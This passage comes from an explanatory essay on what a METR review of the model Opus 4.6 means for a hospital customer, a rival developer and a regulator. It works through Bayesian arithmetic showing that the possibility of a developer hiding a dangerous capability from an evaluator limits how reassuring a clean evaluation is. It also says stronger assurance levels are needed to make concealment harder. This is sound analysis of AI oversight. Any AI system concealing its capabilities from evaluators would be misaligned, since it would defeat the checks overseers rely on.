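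A customer such as a hospital has little reason to change its plans because of METR's review of Opus 4.6. METR examined whether the model could cause a catastrophe by automating research, not whether it summarises patients' notes accurately or keeps them private. If a salesperson offers the review as proof that the product is safe, the hospital should ask for an evaluation of its intended task, on the version it will use. The finding also won't apply if the supplier later moves the hospital to a more capable model.

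A rival developer can learn a lot from the criticisms. Cotra notes that companies find it legally and socially difficult to share detailed information in private, so they learn from one another mainly through public reports. A competitor planning its own staff survey can see that it should offer lower probabilities, use neutral wording and follow up with everyone. But it can't apply the verdict to its own model, because METR's tests and the months without incident were specific to Opus 4.6.

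The rival has to be more sceptical if it is deciding whether to slow its own work in return for a similar promise from Anthropic. Suppose a regulator and a rival both start with a 10% suspicion that some model has a dangerous ability, and an evaluator then reports finding none. An honest test would miss the ability one time in five, and would never report it by mistake. If the regulator trusts the company not to interfere, its suspicion should fall to:

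(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%

The rival thinks that if the ability exists, there is an even chance that the company has successfully hidden it from the evaluator. For the rival, the chance of a false all-clear is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and its suspicion falls only to:

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9) ≈ 6%

More testing of the same kind would barely reduce the rival's suspicion. Even if the test caught every ability the company hadn't hidden, the rival's suspicion would still be about 5%. To reduce it further, the evaluator would have to make concealment harder by moving from AAL-1 or AAL-2 towards AAL-3.
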